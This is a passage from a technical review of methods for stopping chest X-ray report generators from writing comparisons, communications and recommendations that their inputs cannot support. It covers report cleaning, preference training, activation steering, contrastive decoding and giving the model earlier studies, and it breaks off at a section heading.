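Ramesh and colleagues tried both approaches. In the first, FilBERT flagged the sentences that referred to earlier studies and GPT-3 rewrote them. The second used GILBERT, a version of BioBERT that labels every word KEEP or REMOVE. In "hilar prominence suggestive of pulmonary hypertension, unchanged", GILBERT labels only "unchanged" as REMOVE.

The researchers scored the two methods by comparing the words each one deleted with the words human editors deleted. GILBERT's F1 score was 0.84 and the GPT-3 method's was 0.56. This test favors GILBERT because it penalizes GPT-3 for harmless edits, such as shortening "There is seen moderate congestive heart failure" to "Moderate congestive heart failure". But GPT-3 also made real mistakes, such as leaving "No significant interval change" in place.

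GILBERT was also cheaper to run, so the researchers used it to clean 226,759 reports. They called the result MIMIC-PRO in their preprint and CXR-PRO in the published paper. The number of comparison keywords fell by 68%, from 259,376 to 82,074. "Again" almost disappeared, but 42% of the uses of "unchanged" and 94% of the uses of "removal" remained. Some of the remaining keywords are harmless, such as "changes" in "degenerative changes", but "unchanged" is rarely harmless.

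GILBERT also damaged some sentences, leaving fragments such as "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours." In a more serious case, the radiologist had written that an abnormality near metal markers used to guide radiotherapy might be an effect of radiation, but that a recurrence of cancer could not be ruled out. GILBERT deleted the radiation explanation, probably because it contained the word "changes", and kept the warning about cancer.

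The researchers then built CXR-ReDonE, a version of the retrieval system CXR-RePaiR with a newer network for matching images to text. They trained it once on the original reports and once on CXR-PRO, and tested both versions against the reports that the radiologist and students had cleaned. The version trained on CXR-PRO did better on all three scores in all four retrieval settings, but the gains were small. The best BERTScore rose from 0.2292 to 0.2351 and the best RadGraph-F1 from 0.1083 to 0.1112. The 95% confidence intervals of the two versions overlap for eight of the 12 results, including all four for RadGraph-F1. Some of the gain may come from testing on cleaned reports, which favors a model that leaves out comparisons.

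### Dropping whole sentences

A blunter method is to delete every sentence that contains certain strings of letters. In *Improving Medical Visual Representations via Radiology Report Generation*, Quigley, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) deleted sentences containing "prior" or "compar" from the training reports for a model called RadTex. Before this, 43.0% of RadTex's reports referred to an earlier study. After retraining, such references fell by 99.8%, to roughly one report in a thousand. CheXpert F1, which measures how well the diagnoses in a generated report match the radiologist's, fell by 4.0%.

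The 99.8% figure probably overstates the improvement, because the researchers used the same pattern-matching program to clean the training reports and to count references in the output. The program would miss the same wording both times. Neither of its search strings occurs in "stable" or "unchanged", and a sample report from the final model describes the mediastinal contours as "stable in appearance".

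One example shows how removing sentences can reduce accuracy. Ramesh and colleagues print a radiologist's report that describes fractured sternotomy wires and has five sentences. The three that contain "prior" mention a likely pneumonia, the rest of the lungs and the slightly enlarged heart. Without them, the report would not mention the pneumonia or the heart, but would still call the wires "unchanged". A model trained on such reports would learn to leave out findings that are visible on the film.

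Removing these sentences slightly improved how well the image-reading part of RadTex classified nine conditions, raising its AUC from 78.7 to 79.3 (50 is chance and 100 is perfect). The lower F1 may therefore reflect what the model learned to write more than its ability to detect conditions.

### Seven rules for comparisons, messages and recommendations

Nguyen and colleagues also removed communications and recommendations. They gave a language model called Flan-T5-XXL a few worked examples and had it apply seven rules, one at a time:

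| Rule | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Remove comparisons with earlier studies | Lung volumes described as slightly improved "in comparison with the study of ___" | There are slightly improved lung volumes |
| 2. Remove communications | Message sent through a critical results dashboard at 12:57 p.m. | Deleted |
| 3. Remove recommendations | Advice that the patient should not palpate an area | Deleted |
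| 4. Remove previous treatment and image view | Small pneumothorax in a patient "status post right first rib resection" | Small pneumothorax |
| 5. Rewrite new or increased conditions as present | New large right pneumothorax | Large right pneumothorax |
| 6. Rewrite unchanged or partly improved conditions as present | Mild pulmonary edema appears slightly improved | Mild pulmonary edema |
| 7. Rewrite resolved conditions as absent | Resolved opacities in the left mid lung | No opacities in the left mid lung |

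The result for the first rule still contains a comparison, "improved", because the rules make an exception for organs. The researchers chose not to rewrite statements about changes in an organ, because removing the change from "The heart has increased" would leave only "The heart". "Heart size is stable" can therefore remain after all seven rules are applied. Flan-T5 did poorly on the seventh rule, which requires replacing a word instead of just deleting one. It also had a low success rate on the fourth, because radiologists describe previous procedures in many ways.

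After every step, the researchers ran a program called CheXbert to extract the diagnoses, and discarded any edit that changed them. This prevents errors such as the vanishing edema in *TransXplainRRG*, provided that CheXbert labels both versions correctly. The check can also reject a correct edit, such as changing "resolved opacities" to "No opacities", if CheXbert labels the original as having opacities.

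The researchers cleaned 160 sentences by hand. Flan-T5's output matched theirs exactly for 53.1% of the sentences and GILBERT's for 18.8%, though GILBERT was designed to remove only comparisons.

After cleaning, the share of training reports with a comparison keyword fell from 52.6% to 30.5%, and the share with a recommendation keyword fell from 10.5% to 7.3%. GILBERT did slightly better on comparisons but barely reduced recommendations, leaving them at 10.3%. In another cleaned set, made by the XrayGPT model's developers with GPT-3.5, 22.2% of reports had a recommendation keyword, about twice the original rate. This increase may only reflect GPT-3.5 writing "suggest" more often, as in "findings suggest pneumonia", because "suggest" is one of the recommendation keywords.

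The true share of reports with a remaining comparison is probably below 30.5%. *LLM-RG4* tested the keyword lists of Nguyen and colleagues against doctors' labels for 200 reports. The comparison list flagged 99.3% of the reports that contained a comparison, and 90.5% of the reports it flagged did contain one. These figures imply that it also flagged about a third of the reports without a comparison, so it could flag many reports even in a perfectly cleaned set. The false-alarm rate should be lower for impressions alone, which are shorter than the reports in that test.

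The communications list did much worse. It found 57.1% of the reports that contained a communication, and 55.8% of its matches were correct.

### How much did cleaning change the output?

Nguyen and colleagues also counted the generated impressions that contained any keyword for a comparison, communication, recommendation, previous procedure or image view. Such impressions made up 75.6% of those from CXR-RePaiR, 51.8% from CXR-ReDonE and 15.8% from their own model, Pragmatic-LLaMA.

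Cleaning explains only part of these differences. CXR-RePaiR and CXR-ReDonE copy existing sentences, while Pragmatic-LLaMA composes its own and receives the indication. A system that retrieved text from the cleaned reports still had a rate of 44.5%, almost three times Pragmatic-LLaMA's. A version of Pragmatic-LLaMA trained on uncleaned reports had a rate of 32.2%, well below CXR-ReDonE's, though this was measured on a different set of reports.

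A fairer test is their ablation, in which they trained the same language model in three ways. The percentages they give match whole numbers of reports in their development set of 1,837, shown here in parentheses:

| Type of statement | Indication, no cleaning | Indication and cleaning | Cleaning, no indication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 23.5% (431) | 13.0% (239) | 7.2% (133) |
| Communication | 0.54% (10) | 0.49% (9) | 0% (0) |
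| Recommendation | 3.5% (64) | 1.7% (32) | 2.2% (40) |

When the input included the indication, cleaning reduced comparisons in the generated reports by 45%. This is close to the 42% of comparisons removed from the training reports, as one would expect if a model reproduces the patterns in its training data. Recommendations fell by half. Communications differed by only one report, which is no evidence that cleaning helped. F1 for the conditions that the model reported as present hardly changed (0.319 before cleaning and 0.318 after), so rewriting the training reports seems to have avoided the loss of accuracy that occurred with RadTex.

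### Why the indication brings comparisons back

Adding the indication to the cleaned model's input raised comparisons from 7.2% to 13.0%. Nguyen and colleagues found that some indications mention earlier studies or procedures and that the model repeats these details. One indication was a request for an evaluation "for interval changes", and the generated impression began "Interval worsening of multifocal opacities". Another concerned a new pleural effusion in a patient who had already had one drained, and the model wrote that the effusion had "decreased in size".

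Copying from the indications cannot fully explain these sentences. The first indication included "interval" but not "worsening", and the second contained nothing about the effusion having shrunk. A request to look for interval changes makes it very likely that an earlier film exists. The model could have learned what radiologists usually write about such patients from the comparisons that remained in the training reports after cleaning.

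Pragmatic-LLaMA's rate of unsupported statements was also higher when the indication mentioned pneumothorax, at 28.7% compared with 15.8% over the whole test set. CXR-RePaiR's rate rose too, from 75.6% to 90.1%, although that system does not receive the indication. The films themselves may therefore contain clues, such as chest tubes, that prompt comparisons. But Pragmatic-LLaMA's rate rose by a much larger factor, which suggests that the indication itself also had an effect.

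Cleaning the target reports does not remove references to unavailable images from the input. *CCD* (2025) describes another case of this problem, in which the clinical text refers to earlier X-rays and a lateral view although the model has only one frontal film.

The ablation lacks a fourth model, trained on uncleaned reports without the indication. This is the usual starting point for an image-only system, so the experiment does not measure how much cleaning would help one. If the indication adds the same number of percentage points with or without cleaning, the missing model would make comparisons in 17.7% of its impressions, and cleaning would reduce comparisons by 59%. If the indication instead multiplies the rate by the same factor, the figures would be 13.1% and 45%. The true reduction could lie outside this range, because cleaning and the indication may interact in another way.

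### Extracting phrases instead of editing sentences

Some newer systems break reports into short phrases, which avoids the problem of editing sentences. *RA-RRG* (Park, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) uses the language model Llama 3.1 to extract the key clinical phrases from each findings section and leave out comparisons. It then retrieves the phrases that best match a new film, and GPT-4o writes a report from them.

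On 3,858 test images, the phrase-based version of the system used the word "unchanged" in one report (0.03%), while a version that worked with whole sentences used it in 73.46% of reports. The phrase-based version also matched the radiologists' diagnoses slightly better, with an F1 of 0.507 against 0.489. Extracting a phrase such as "large pneumothorax" keeps the finding even when the original sentence began with "new", so this method can avoid the loss of accuracy caused by dropping whole sentences.

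"Increased" still appeared in 19.1% of the reports. About a third of its uses were in the phrase "increased interstitial marking", which describes how the lungs look on a single film. The other 591 uses may or may not be comparisons. Park and colleagues also instructed GPT-4o to avoid hallucinations, so the phrases may not be the only cause of the improvement. The researchers counted only comparison keywords, and no radiologist assessed the reports.

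### What happens to valid comparisons?

The main objection to cleaning is that a model trained without comparisons cannot learn to make valid ones. *LLM-RG4* argues that cleaning reports for single-image models removes so much information that the reports may no longer serve their purpose. Kang and colleagues prefer to give the model the patient's earlier studies and keep the comparisons.

The objection is weak for a system that receives only the current film. Any comparison it made would be a guess, so cleaning removes nothing it could do reliably. If its draft reads "moderate right pleural effusion", the radiologist has to add whether the effusion has grown. The objection is much stronger for a system that also receives the earlier film or report. If its developers trained it on CXR-PRO, it would have the evidence for a comparison but would have seen few examples of one in training.

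In MIMIC-CXR, training an image-only model on patients with no earlier study in the collection is a poor substitute for cleaning the reports. *LLM-RG4* found that 39.9% of the about 16,900 training reports with a single view and no earlier report still contained a comparison. The radiologists had presumably seen earlier films that are not in the collection.

Llama 3 rewrites each training report to match the inputs the model will receive, and a classifier called DiscBERT checks it for comparisons, previous procedures, views and communications that those inputs cannot support. This repeats up to three times, and the researchers discard a report if the diagnoses in its impression change. Comparisons can stay when the model will receive a frontal film and an earlier report, and 77.4% of those training reports contain one, compared with 0.3% when there is no earlier report. The cleaning removes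 communications in every case but keeps recommendations.

When given a single film, the resulting model included unsupported information in 1.5% of its reports, compared with 54.9% to 91.7% for six other models. DiscBERT helped clean the training reports and also produced these counts, so the test is partly circular, like RadTex's. But DiscBERT agreed closely with the doctors' labels on the 200 reports, with an F1 of 0.974 for comparisons and 0.979 for communications, which makes the 1.5% more credible than RadTex's figure.

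The 1.5% does not include recommendations, and the cleaning adds one to some reports. When a report described a lateral view that the model would not receive, the researchers replaced the description with the sentence "The lateral view is recommended to assist in diagnosis". A model trained on these reports could learn to recommend a lateral view for patients who have already had one.

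## Can an already trained model be corrected?

Cleaning the training reports helps only after retraining, which is expensive for a large model and must be repeated after every update. Preference training continues training a finished model on pairs of reports, one with comparisons and one with most of them removed. Activation steering changes the model's internal values while it writes, without changing its parameters. Researchers have used both methods to reduce invented comparisons, but the evidence for preference training is stronger.

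### How preference training works

Direct preference optimization (DPO) requires a prompt x (the X-ray and any background text), a preferred report y<sub>w</sub> and a dispreferred report y<sub>l</sub>. It also requires two copies of the model. The reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, stays as it was, while training adjusts the parameters θ of the other copy, π<sub>θ</sub>. The loss for one pair is

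$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)\big] - \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_l|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)\big]\Big)$$

Here π(y|x) is the probability a model gives to report y. The first bracket is the change in the log-probability of the preferred report since training began, and the second is the same change for the dispreferred report. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−z</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how much a given change affects the loss. Banerjee and colleagues set β to 0.1.

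Suppose that each report has two sentences and differs from the other only in the first. These are invented log-probabilities:

| Report | Sentence | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Consolidation is present. | −7.0 | −5.5 | +1.5 |
| Preferred | There is a small left effusion. | −5.0 | −5.5 | −0.5 |
| Dispreferred | Consolidation has worsened. | −5.0 | −8.0 | −3.0 |
| Dispreferred | There is a small left effusion. | −5.0 | −7.0 | −2.0 |

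Before training, both brackets are zero, so the loss is −log 0.5 = 0.69. After training, the log-probability of the preferred report has risen by 1.0 and that of the dispreferred report has fallen by 5.0, so the loss is −log σ(0.1 × 6.0) = 0.44. The dispreferred report has gone from about seven times as probable as the preferred one to about 1/55 as probable.

Ordinary fine-tuning would use only the preferred report and would lower the probability of "has worsened" only indirectly. DPO lowers it directly, but its loss depends only on the difference between the changes in the two reports' log-probabilities. If the log-probability of the preferred report had fallen by 1.0 and that of the dispreferred report by 7.0, the loss would also be 0.44, although the model would have become less likely to write either report. A developer therefore has to check separately that the reports are still accurate.

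### Weighting the sentences that matter

The effusion sentence in the example is correct, yet it accounts for 1.5 of the gap of 6.0, because its probability fell further in the dispreferred report. Banerjee and colleagues worried that the standard loss would penalize correct sentences in this way. In their weighted version, they replace each log π(y|x) with

$$f(\pi, y, x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \,\log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_1 \ldots y_{i-1})$$

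where y<sub>i</sub> is the i-th line of the report. The weight w<sub>i</sub> is 1 for a line that contains a comparison or replaces one, and γ for any other line. Setting γ to 1 gives the standard loss, and setting it to 0 ignores the unrelated lines. In the example, the gap is 6.0 when γ is 1, 5.25 when it is 0.5 and 4.5 when it is 0, so the losses are 0.44, 0.46 and 0.49.

The weighting does not always make a difference. If the effusion sentence came first in both reports, the model would give it the same probability in each, because the preceding text would be identical. The two terms would then cancel for any γ. The standard loss therefore affects correct sentences only when they come after the first edit.

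Ignoring unrelated lines by setting γ to 0 also has a drawback. GPT-4 labeled 11,468 lines in the training reports, such as "No significant changes from last exam", for complete removal. If such a deletion is the only edit in a report, the preferred report has no lines that count in training. Training then makes the deleted line less probable without making any particular alternative more probable.

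### What preference training achieved

Banerjee and colleagues started with a model they had already trained on MIMIC-CXR. The model joins an image encoder to the language model Llama 2. They chose 20,000 training reports containing the letters "compar" and had GPT-4 remove the comparisons, which left 19,806 usable pairs. They tested five versions of the model on 1,383 studies and counted comparisons with their 43 strings. The readers who counted comparisons by hand in 33 of the studies also looked for major errors, meaning discrepancies with the original report that were likely to affect the patient's care.

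| Version | Lines with a comparison, per report | Reports with a comparison | RadGraph-F1, original references | Reports with a major error (of 33) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1.34 | 51.6% | 0.2005 | 64% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.28 | 56.0% | 0.2604 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 0.1937 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 0.1746 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 0.1968 | 70% |

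DPO reduced the number of lines with comparisons by 69% to 79%. The expert readers found a similar pattern, with smaller reductions. By the automatic count, at least a fifth of the reports still contained a comparison.

The version with the fewest comparisons was also the least accurate, and the loss of accuracy is probably real. The rise in major errors from 64% to 85% amounts to seven reports and could be due to chance, but RadGraph-F1 fell too, and the 95% confidence intervals for the starting model and the γ = 0.5 version do not overlap. RadGraph-F1 was lower even against the edited references, which should favor a model that makes few comparisons.

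It is less clear that γ caused it, because the versions with γ at 0 and at 1 both did better. The researchers report one model for each setting, the copy with the best average rank for accuracy and for making few comparisons among those saved every 2,000 steps. A second training run might have ranked the three settings differently.

With γ at 0 or 1, the model made almost as few comparisons and lost little or no accuracy. But nearly two-thirds of the starting model's reports contained a major error, and removing comparisons did not fix those errors.

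### Why did ordinary fine-tuning fail?

Ordinary fine-tuning on the same edited reports barely reduced the number of comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data cannot solve the problem without the DPO loss. But when Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on cleaned reports, it made comparisons 45% less often.

The two results are compatible, because the edited reports still contained many comparisons. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the lines that matched the 43 strings. The researchers had chosen reports that made comparisons, so the originals averaged 2.95 matching lines each and the edited versions still averaged 1.17. Before fine-tuning, the model's own reports averaged only 1.34. If fine-tuning makes a model's reports more like the ones it is trained on, the average could be expected to fall to about 1.17 at most, and it fell to 1.28. Nguyen and colleagues' cleaning,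 by contrast, removed 42% of the comparisons from the reports used to train their model.

The fine-tuning was also light. The researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, with a peak learning rate of 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. *CWCD* (Srivastava, Bhosale and colleagues, 2026) trained LoRA weights for another report generator at a rate 200 times as high, though with a different optimizer. Light training may explain why the model stopped at 1.28, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the same training changed the model enough to raise RadGraph-F1 from 0.2005 to 0.2604. Longer training on these reports would still have taught it to write more than one comparison per report.

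DPO can do better with the same imperfect edits because it learns from the difference between the original and edited reports. A comparison that GPT-4 missed appears in both, so its effects largely cancel. The model learns to favor reports with fewer comparisons, and its comparison rate can fall well below that of the preferred reports, as it did in reaching 0.28.

Ordinary fine-tuning on fully cleaned reports, with the same settings, would test this explanation, but the researchers did not try it. They also did not apply fine-tuning and DPO one after the other, which would be worth trying because fine-tuning gave the best accuracy scores and DPO the fewest comparisons.

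### From paired reports to a steering vector

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If writing comparisons corresponds to a particular direction in the space of hidden states, then pushing the model in the opposite direction should make comparisons less likely. Li and colleagues look for that direction as follows:

1. They pair original MIMIC-CXR reports with the versions that Ramesh and colleagues had cleaned of comparisons, and select 5,000 pairs.
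2. They run the model on the X-ray with each version of the report, record the hidden state at the last token in every layer, and subtract the cleaned version's values from the original's.
3. A language model splits the reports into findings and sorts these into classes, such as improved, worsened, unchanged and device-related.
4. For each class, they compute the first principal component, which is the direction in which the differences vary most.
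5. They apply QR decomposition, which turns the class directions into unit vectors at right angles to one another. The average of these vectors, scaled to length 1, is the steering vector v.

While the model writes, the software replaces each selected hidden state h with

$$\tilde{h} = \lVert h \rVert \,\operatorname{norm}\!\left(\frac{h}{\lVert h \rVert} + \lambda v\right)$$

where norm scales a vector to length 1, so the hidden state changes direction but keeps its length. The strength λ is negative when the goal is to suppress comparisons. For BiomedGPT on MIMIC-CXR, the best setting was λ = −0.3, applied to the outputs of the attention modules.

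This adds almost no computing time. A hospital could also switch it off when the model receives an earlier film, which Li and colleagues see as an advantage over retraining on cleaned reports.

### Does the geometry isolate a style?

Li and colleagues argue that all the classes share the style of a comparison but differ in clinical content, so averaging should preserve the style and cancel out the content. They describe the result as perpendicular to the features that represent the image. But QR decomposition only makes the class directions perpendicular to one another, and the calculation includes no direction that represents the image or the clinical content.

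An example in two dimensions shows what the QR step does. Let the horizontal axis stand for the shared style and the vertical axis for clinical content, with worsening above and improvement below. The two class directions start 30° above and 30° below the horizontal:

| | "Worsened" | "Improved" | Average | Angle from the style axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before QR | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.87, −0.50) | (0.87, 0) | 0° |
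| After QR | (0.87, 0.50) | (0.50, −0.87) | (0.68, −0.18) | 15° |

Without QR, the average points exactly along the style axis. QR keeps the first vector and removes from the second its component along the first, including much of the style they share. The average then contains some clinical content, so steering against it would push the model slightly toward "worsened". Listing the two classes in the opposite order would reverse the error.

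The more the classes have in common, the larger the error. If the directions start only 10° from the horizontal, the final average is 35° off. The average is exact only when the two directions start at right angles, in which case QR changes nothing.

A principal component can also point either way along its line, and the published algorithm has no step to make the signs consistent across classes. If the second vector in the example were reversed after QR, the average would be 75° from the style axis.

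The vector may still work for other reasons. In the researchers' control tests, random and shuffled vectors did not suppress comparisons, so the calculated vector does contain some relevant information. It also outperformed a vector computed from all the differences together. But that vector omitted both the sorting into classes and the QR step, so it is unclear from this test which of them helped. A plain average of the class directions would be a better baseline.

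### What steering changed

Li and colleagues tested each model on samples of 1,000 cases. This table gives each score without steering, then with it. Lower is better for the FilBERT score and the span rate, their two main measures of comparisons, and higher is better for macro-F1, the average F1 over 14 diagnostic labels.

| Model | Test collection | FilBERT score | Span rate | CheXpert macro-F1 |
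|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedGPT | MIMIC-CXR | 0.2373 → 0.1889 | 0.0081 → 0.0079 | 0.2242 → 0.3208 |
| BiomedGPT | CheXpert Plus | 0.2230 → 0.1532 | 0.1576 → 0.1720 | 0.3030 → 0.3234 |
| BiomedGPT | IU-Xray | 0.1980 → 0.1241 | 0.1663 → 0.1195 | 0.4115 → 0.4162 |
| Smaller encoder-decoder model | MIMIC-CXR | 0.2703 → 0.2903 | 0.0111 → 0.0113 | 0.1769 → 0.1730 |
| LLaVA-Med | MIMIC-CXR | 0.0505 → 0.0505 | 0 → 0 | 0.1837 → 0.1837 |

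On MIMIC-CXR, the FilBERT score fell by 20% and the number of sentences with a listed cue fell by 26%, but the span rate hardly changed. On CheXpert Plus, the FilBERT score fell by 31%, while the number of such sentences fell by only 2% and the span rate rose. All three measures improved substantially only on IU-Xray, a public collection from Indiana University.

The researchers computed the vector from MIMIC-CXR alone, so the results on CheXpert Plus and IU-Xray suggest that it transfers to other collections. However, the table shows the best setting for each collection, and these settings differ. Steering worked best on the attention outputs at a strength of −0.5 for CheXpert Plus, and on all layers at −0.1 for IU-Xray. A hospital would have to run its own tests to find a suitable setting.

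The large gain in macro-F1 on MIMIC-CXR is doubtful. The paper lists a variant with a steering strength of zero, whose FilBERT score and span rate match the unsteered model's to four decimal places. But its macro-F1 is 0.2950, about three-quarters of the way from the unsteered score to the best steered one. Reports that had hardly changed should not have scored so much higher, so most of the gain may be unrelated to suppressing comparisons.

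The printed examples also show that steering removed more than comparisons. One unsteered impression is about 40 words long and mentions an enlarged heart, pacemaker leads and the absence of a pneumothorax. The steered version reads "mild pulmonary edema with bilateral pleural effusions". A much shorter report will usually contain fewer comparisons, whatever the model has learned about style.

In another example, the unsteered impression places the tip of a PICC line (a long catheter inserted through the arm) in the superior vena cava, the large vein that leads into the heart. The steered impression places it in the left brachiocephalic vein, farther from the heart. Steering changed a clinical finding here, not just the style, and at least one of the two positions must be wrong. No radiologist assessed the steered reports.

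LLaVA-Med did not respond to steering. Li and colleagues attribute this to its design, which feeds in image features at the start instead of using cross-attention to draw on them before each word. But the unsteered model made hardly any comparisons, so there was almost nothing to suppress. The smaller model does use cross-attention, yet its FilBERT score got worse with the main steering vector. A vector based on 50 hand-picked pairs with single-word edits lowered that model's FilBERT score to 0.2220, though its span rate rose.

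### Steering by individual features

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) tried a finer method on MAIRA-2. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each hidden state using a few active "features" out of 16,384. GPT-4o then described each feature from examples of text that activated it. Only 288 descriptions (1.8%) reliably predicted when the feature would be active.

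One feature's description was "Describing findings without comparison to prior images". In the printed example, the original report compares the lungs with an earlier study and calls the outlines of the heart and surrounding tissue "unchanged". When the researchers strengthened the feature, MAIRA-2 wrote that lung volumes "are low" and called the outlines "unremarkable". The comparisons disappeared, and the rest of the report stayed nearly the same. MAIRA-2 received earlier studies when they were available, so the example shows that the feature can control wording but doesn't show that it can remove an unsupported claim.

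Such clean results were rare. The researchers steered with 67 features on 7,906 studies and had a language model judge the changes. With the best feature, 11.3% of the reports changed only in the intended way. Overall, unintended changes were more common than intended ones, and about 35% of reports did not change noticeably.

Bouzid and colleagues say steering might prevent invented notes about communication with doctors. When they strengthened a feature related to immediate notification by telephone, more than half of the reports changed in unintended ways, and almost none changed as intended. In the printed example, the model added a small pneumothorax and a left pleural effusion instead of a phone call, although the original report had stated that there was no pneumothorax.

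The feature may represent urgent findings as well as the calls that go with them, so the pneumothorax may not be a random error. In that case, weakening the feature to prevent invented calls could also make the model miss a real pneumothorax. Features that had little intended effect when strengthened also tended to have little when weakened, which is another reason to doubt that weakening this one would work.

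*SelfCue* (2026), which presents a method for CT reports, cites a study in which researchers could detect a medical model's failures from its hidden states, but adding a fixed steering vector did not correct them.

### Correcting word probabilities

Contrastive decoding leaves the hidden states alone and adjusts the probability of each word just before the model chooses it. Srivastava and colleagues run the model twice for every token, once with the full X-ray I and once with the relevant region hidden, I<sub>masked</sub>. They then choose the token with the highest value of

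$$(1+\alpha)\log P(y_t \mid I) - \alpha \log P(y_t \mid I_{\text{masked}})$$

The paper sets α to 1. A token becomes less likely relative to other tokens if the model would have been just as likely to write it without seeing the region.

This should help with comparisons that come from learned wording patterns. Suppose the model gives "unchanged" a probability of 60% and "enlarged" 40% when the heart is visible in the input, and 80% and 20% when it is not. The correction changes the probabilities to 36% and 64%, so the model writes "enlarged".

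The correction can also make an unsupported comparison more likely. If the masked region includes a breathing tube that suggests an earlier film exists, masking it may make "unchanged" less likely. If the probability of "unchanged" is 60% with the full image and 40% with the masked one, the correction would raise it to 77%. The correction favors any word that depends on the masked region, including a comparison that the model has only guessed from a clue there.

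Srivastava and colleagues did not count comparisons, so nobody knows which effect is more common. For findings, which they did measure, precision rose from 65.5% to 68.6% while recall fell from 63.4% to 61.1%. Much of the overall improvement came from writing the report in eight separate sections. With that change alone, F1 for findings was 62.57, slightly higher than the 62.51 for the full method. The full method also needs two passes through the model for every token in all eight sections. The researchers still consider the project exploratory, according to *New AI method curbs hallucinations in automated chest X-ray reports* (Page, 2026).

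*CCD* uses a separate classifier to estimate the probability of each of 14 conditions from the film. It then adds the likely conditions to the report model's prompt and adjusts the model's word probabilities to match. This raised MAIRA-2's Temporal-F1, a score for correct descriptions of change, from 12.1 to 17.6 on MIMIC-CXR. But the model had only one frontal film, so any correct description of change was a guess. The score may have risen because the model made fewer wrong comparisons or because it made more correct guesses.

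### What recent training methods reward

Reinforcement learning could discourage unsupported claims if the reward penalized them. In GRPO, a common algorithm, the model writes several reports on the same film and a program scores them. Training then makes the higher-scoring reports more probable. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes earlier systems that used a clinical quality score or a combination of objectives as the reward.

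Many such scores measure agreement with the radiologist's report, which can encourage guessing. *Online Iterative Self-Alignment for Radiology Report Generation* (2025) uses them to rank a model's drafts and turns the rankings into preference pairs, so a lucky guess could end up in the preferred draft. *EditGRPO* (2025) inserts correct information from the radiologist's report into the drafts during training. Its training data include successive studies of the same patient, so some comparisons may be supported, but the risk of unsupported ones remains when the model receives a single film.

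Rewarding a model for locating regions correctly does not solve this either. In *Enhancing Visual Reasoning in Chest X-Ray Report Generation Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model describes the film region by region, draws a box around each one, and receives credit for the content only if the box is in the right place. "The heart is unchanged" can meet that condition because the heart is easy to locate.

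Preference training can also correct a model that reports too few findings. In *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation*, Kobayashi, Ramesh and colleagues (2026) edit a model's reports to create pairs in which one version mentions a finding and the other omits it. They aim to keep the model from copying radiologists' omissions, such as leaving out an enlarged heart when the doctor asked only about a tube.

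The most direct attempt to penalize unsupported content comes from ultrasound. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Report Imitation* that a sonographer sees a moving image, while the model receives only a few stored frames. They had language models split each report into single statements and judge whether two stored images supported each one. A radiologist who checked a sample marked 25.2% of the assessable statements as unsupported. The language models' labels agreed with the radiologist's 78.9% of the time.

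Yang and colleagues then trained a model on 21,869 preference pairs. Some of the rejected reports contain unsupported statements, while others are so cautious that they leave out visible findings. Without the second kind, a model could avoid unsupported claims by saying very little, as the steered BiomedGPT sometimes did. The finished model scored 74.2 on the researchers' clinical scale, compared with 55.0 for an earlier ultrasound model. That gain also reflects two previous stages of training, so it doesn't show how much the preference pairs contributed.

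None of these preference, reinforcement or decoding experiments appears to have targeted invented communications or recommendations in chest X-ray reports, or counted them separately. Bouzid and colleagues' telephone feature comes closest.

Communications should be easier to correct than comparisons. A developer could delete the sentence about a phone call from a report and use the two versions as a preference pair. The rest of the report would not need rewriting, because the deleted sentence describes nothing on the film. The classifier in *LLM-RG4* already finds such statements reliably. Recommendations would take more work, because someone would first have to decide which ones the inputs support. If the preferred report always lacked recommendations, the model would also learn to withhold a CT recommendation that a visible nodule justifies.

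## Does giving the model the missing information solve the problem?

A developer can keep comparisons in the training reports and give the model the earlier film. The model then has evidence for "unchanged", and it can learn to treat patients with and without an earlier film differently. In the two main experiments, this cut invented comparisons by 41% to 53%. But a model with both films can still compare them wrongly, and recent tests suggest it often does.

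### How a model receives an earlier study

Several of the researchers who later built MAIRA-2 published BioViL-T, an early model of this kind, in 2023. According to *CT-ΔBench* (2026), the model learns from sequences of images and reports, and its developers also released MS-CXR-T, a test set for judging change over time.

MAIRA-2 receives the earlier study as part of its prompt. The prompt labels each film's 1,369 patches as the current frontal, current lateral or prior frontal image, and then gives the text of the earlier report. If there is no earlier study, Bannur and colleagues delete the parts of the prompt about it, so the prompt never refers to an image the model does not have.

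Other models have a fixed slot for the earlier film, which must be filled even when there isn't one. *A Review of Longitudinal Radiology Report Generation* (2025) lists three options: zeros, a placeholder token, or a copy of the current film. Jeong and colleagues used a copy when they tested Libra, a model built for pairs of films, because its developers recommend this when no earlier film is available. The copy could encourage the error it is meant to avoid, because a perfectly stable patient would also have two identical films, and "unchanged" would be a correct reading of them. Libra can avoid this error only if it has learned that an exact copy means there is no earlier film.

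Most models use only the most recent earlier study, though some use as many as five. *TALON* (2026) presents a model that accepts a variable number of earlier films, including none, along with the time since each one.

CXRMate (2024) writes its own reports on the earlier films and uses those as input, according to *SURE-Med* (2025). If it misses an effusion on the old film, it may call the same effusion "new" on the current one. *SURE-Med* warns that earlier studies can introduce content that does not match the current image, and keeps only the entries from the earlier report that match. This should stop the model from copying some outdated findings. It could also discard the evidence for "resolved", since a pneumothorax that has disappeared no longer matches the current film.

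### What happened when MAIRA-2 lost its earlier studies

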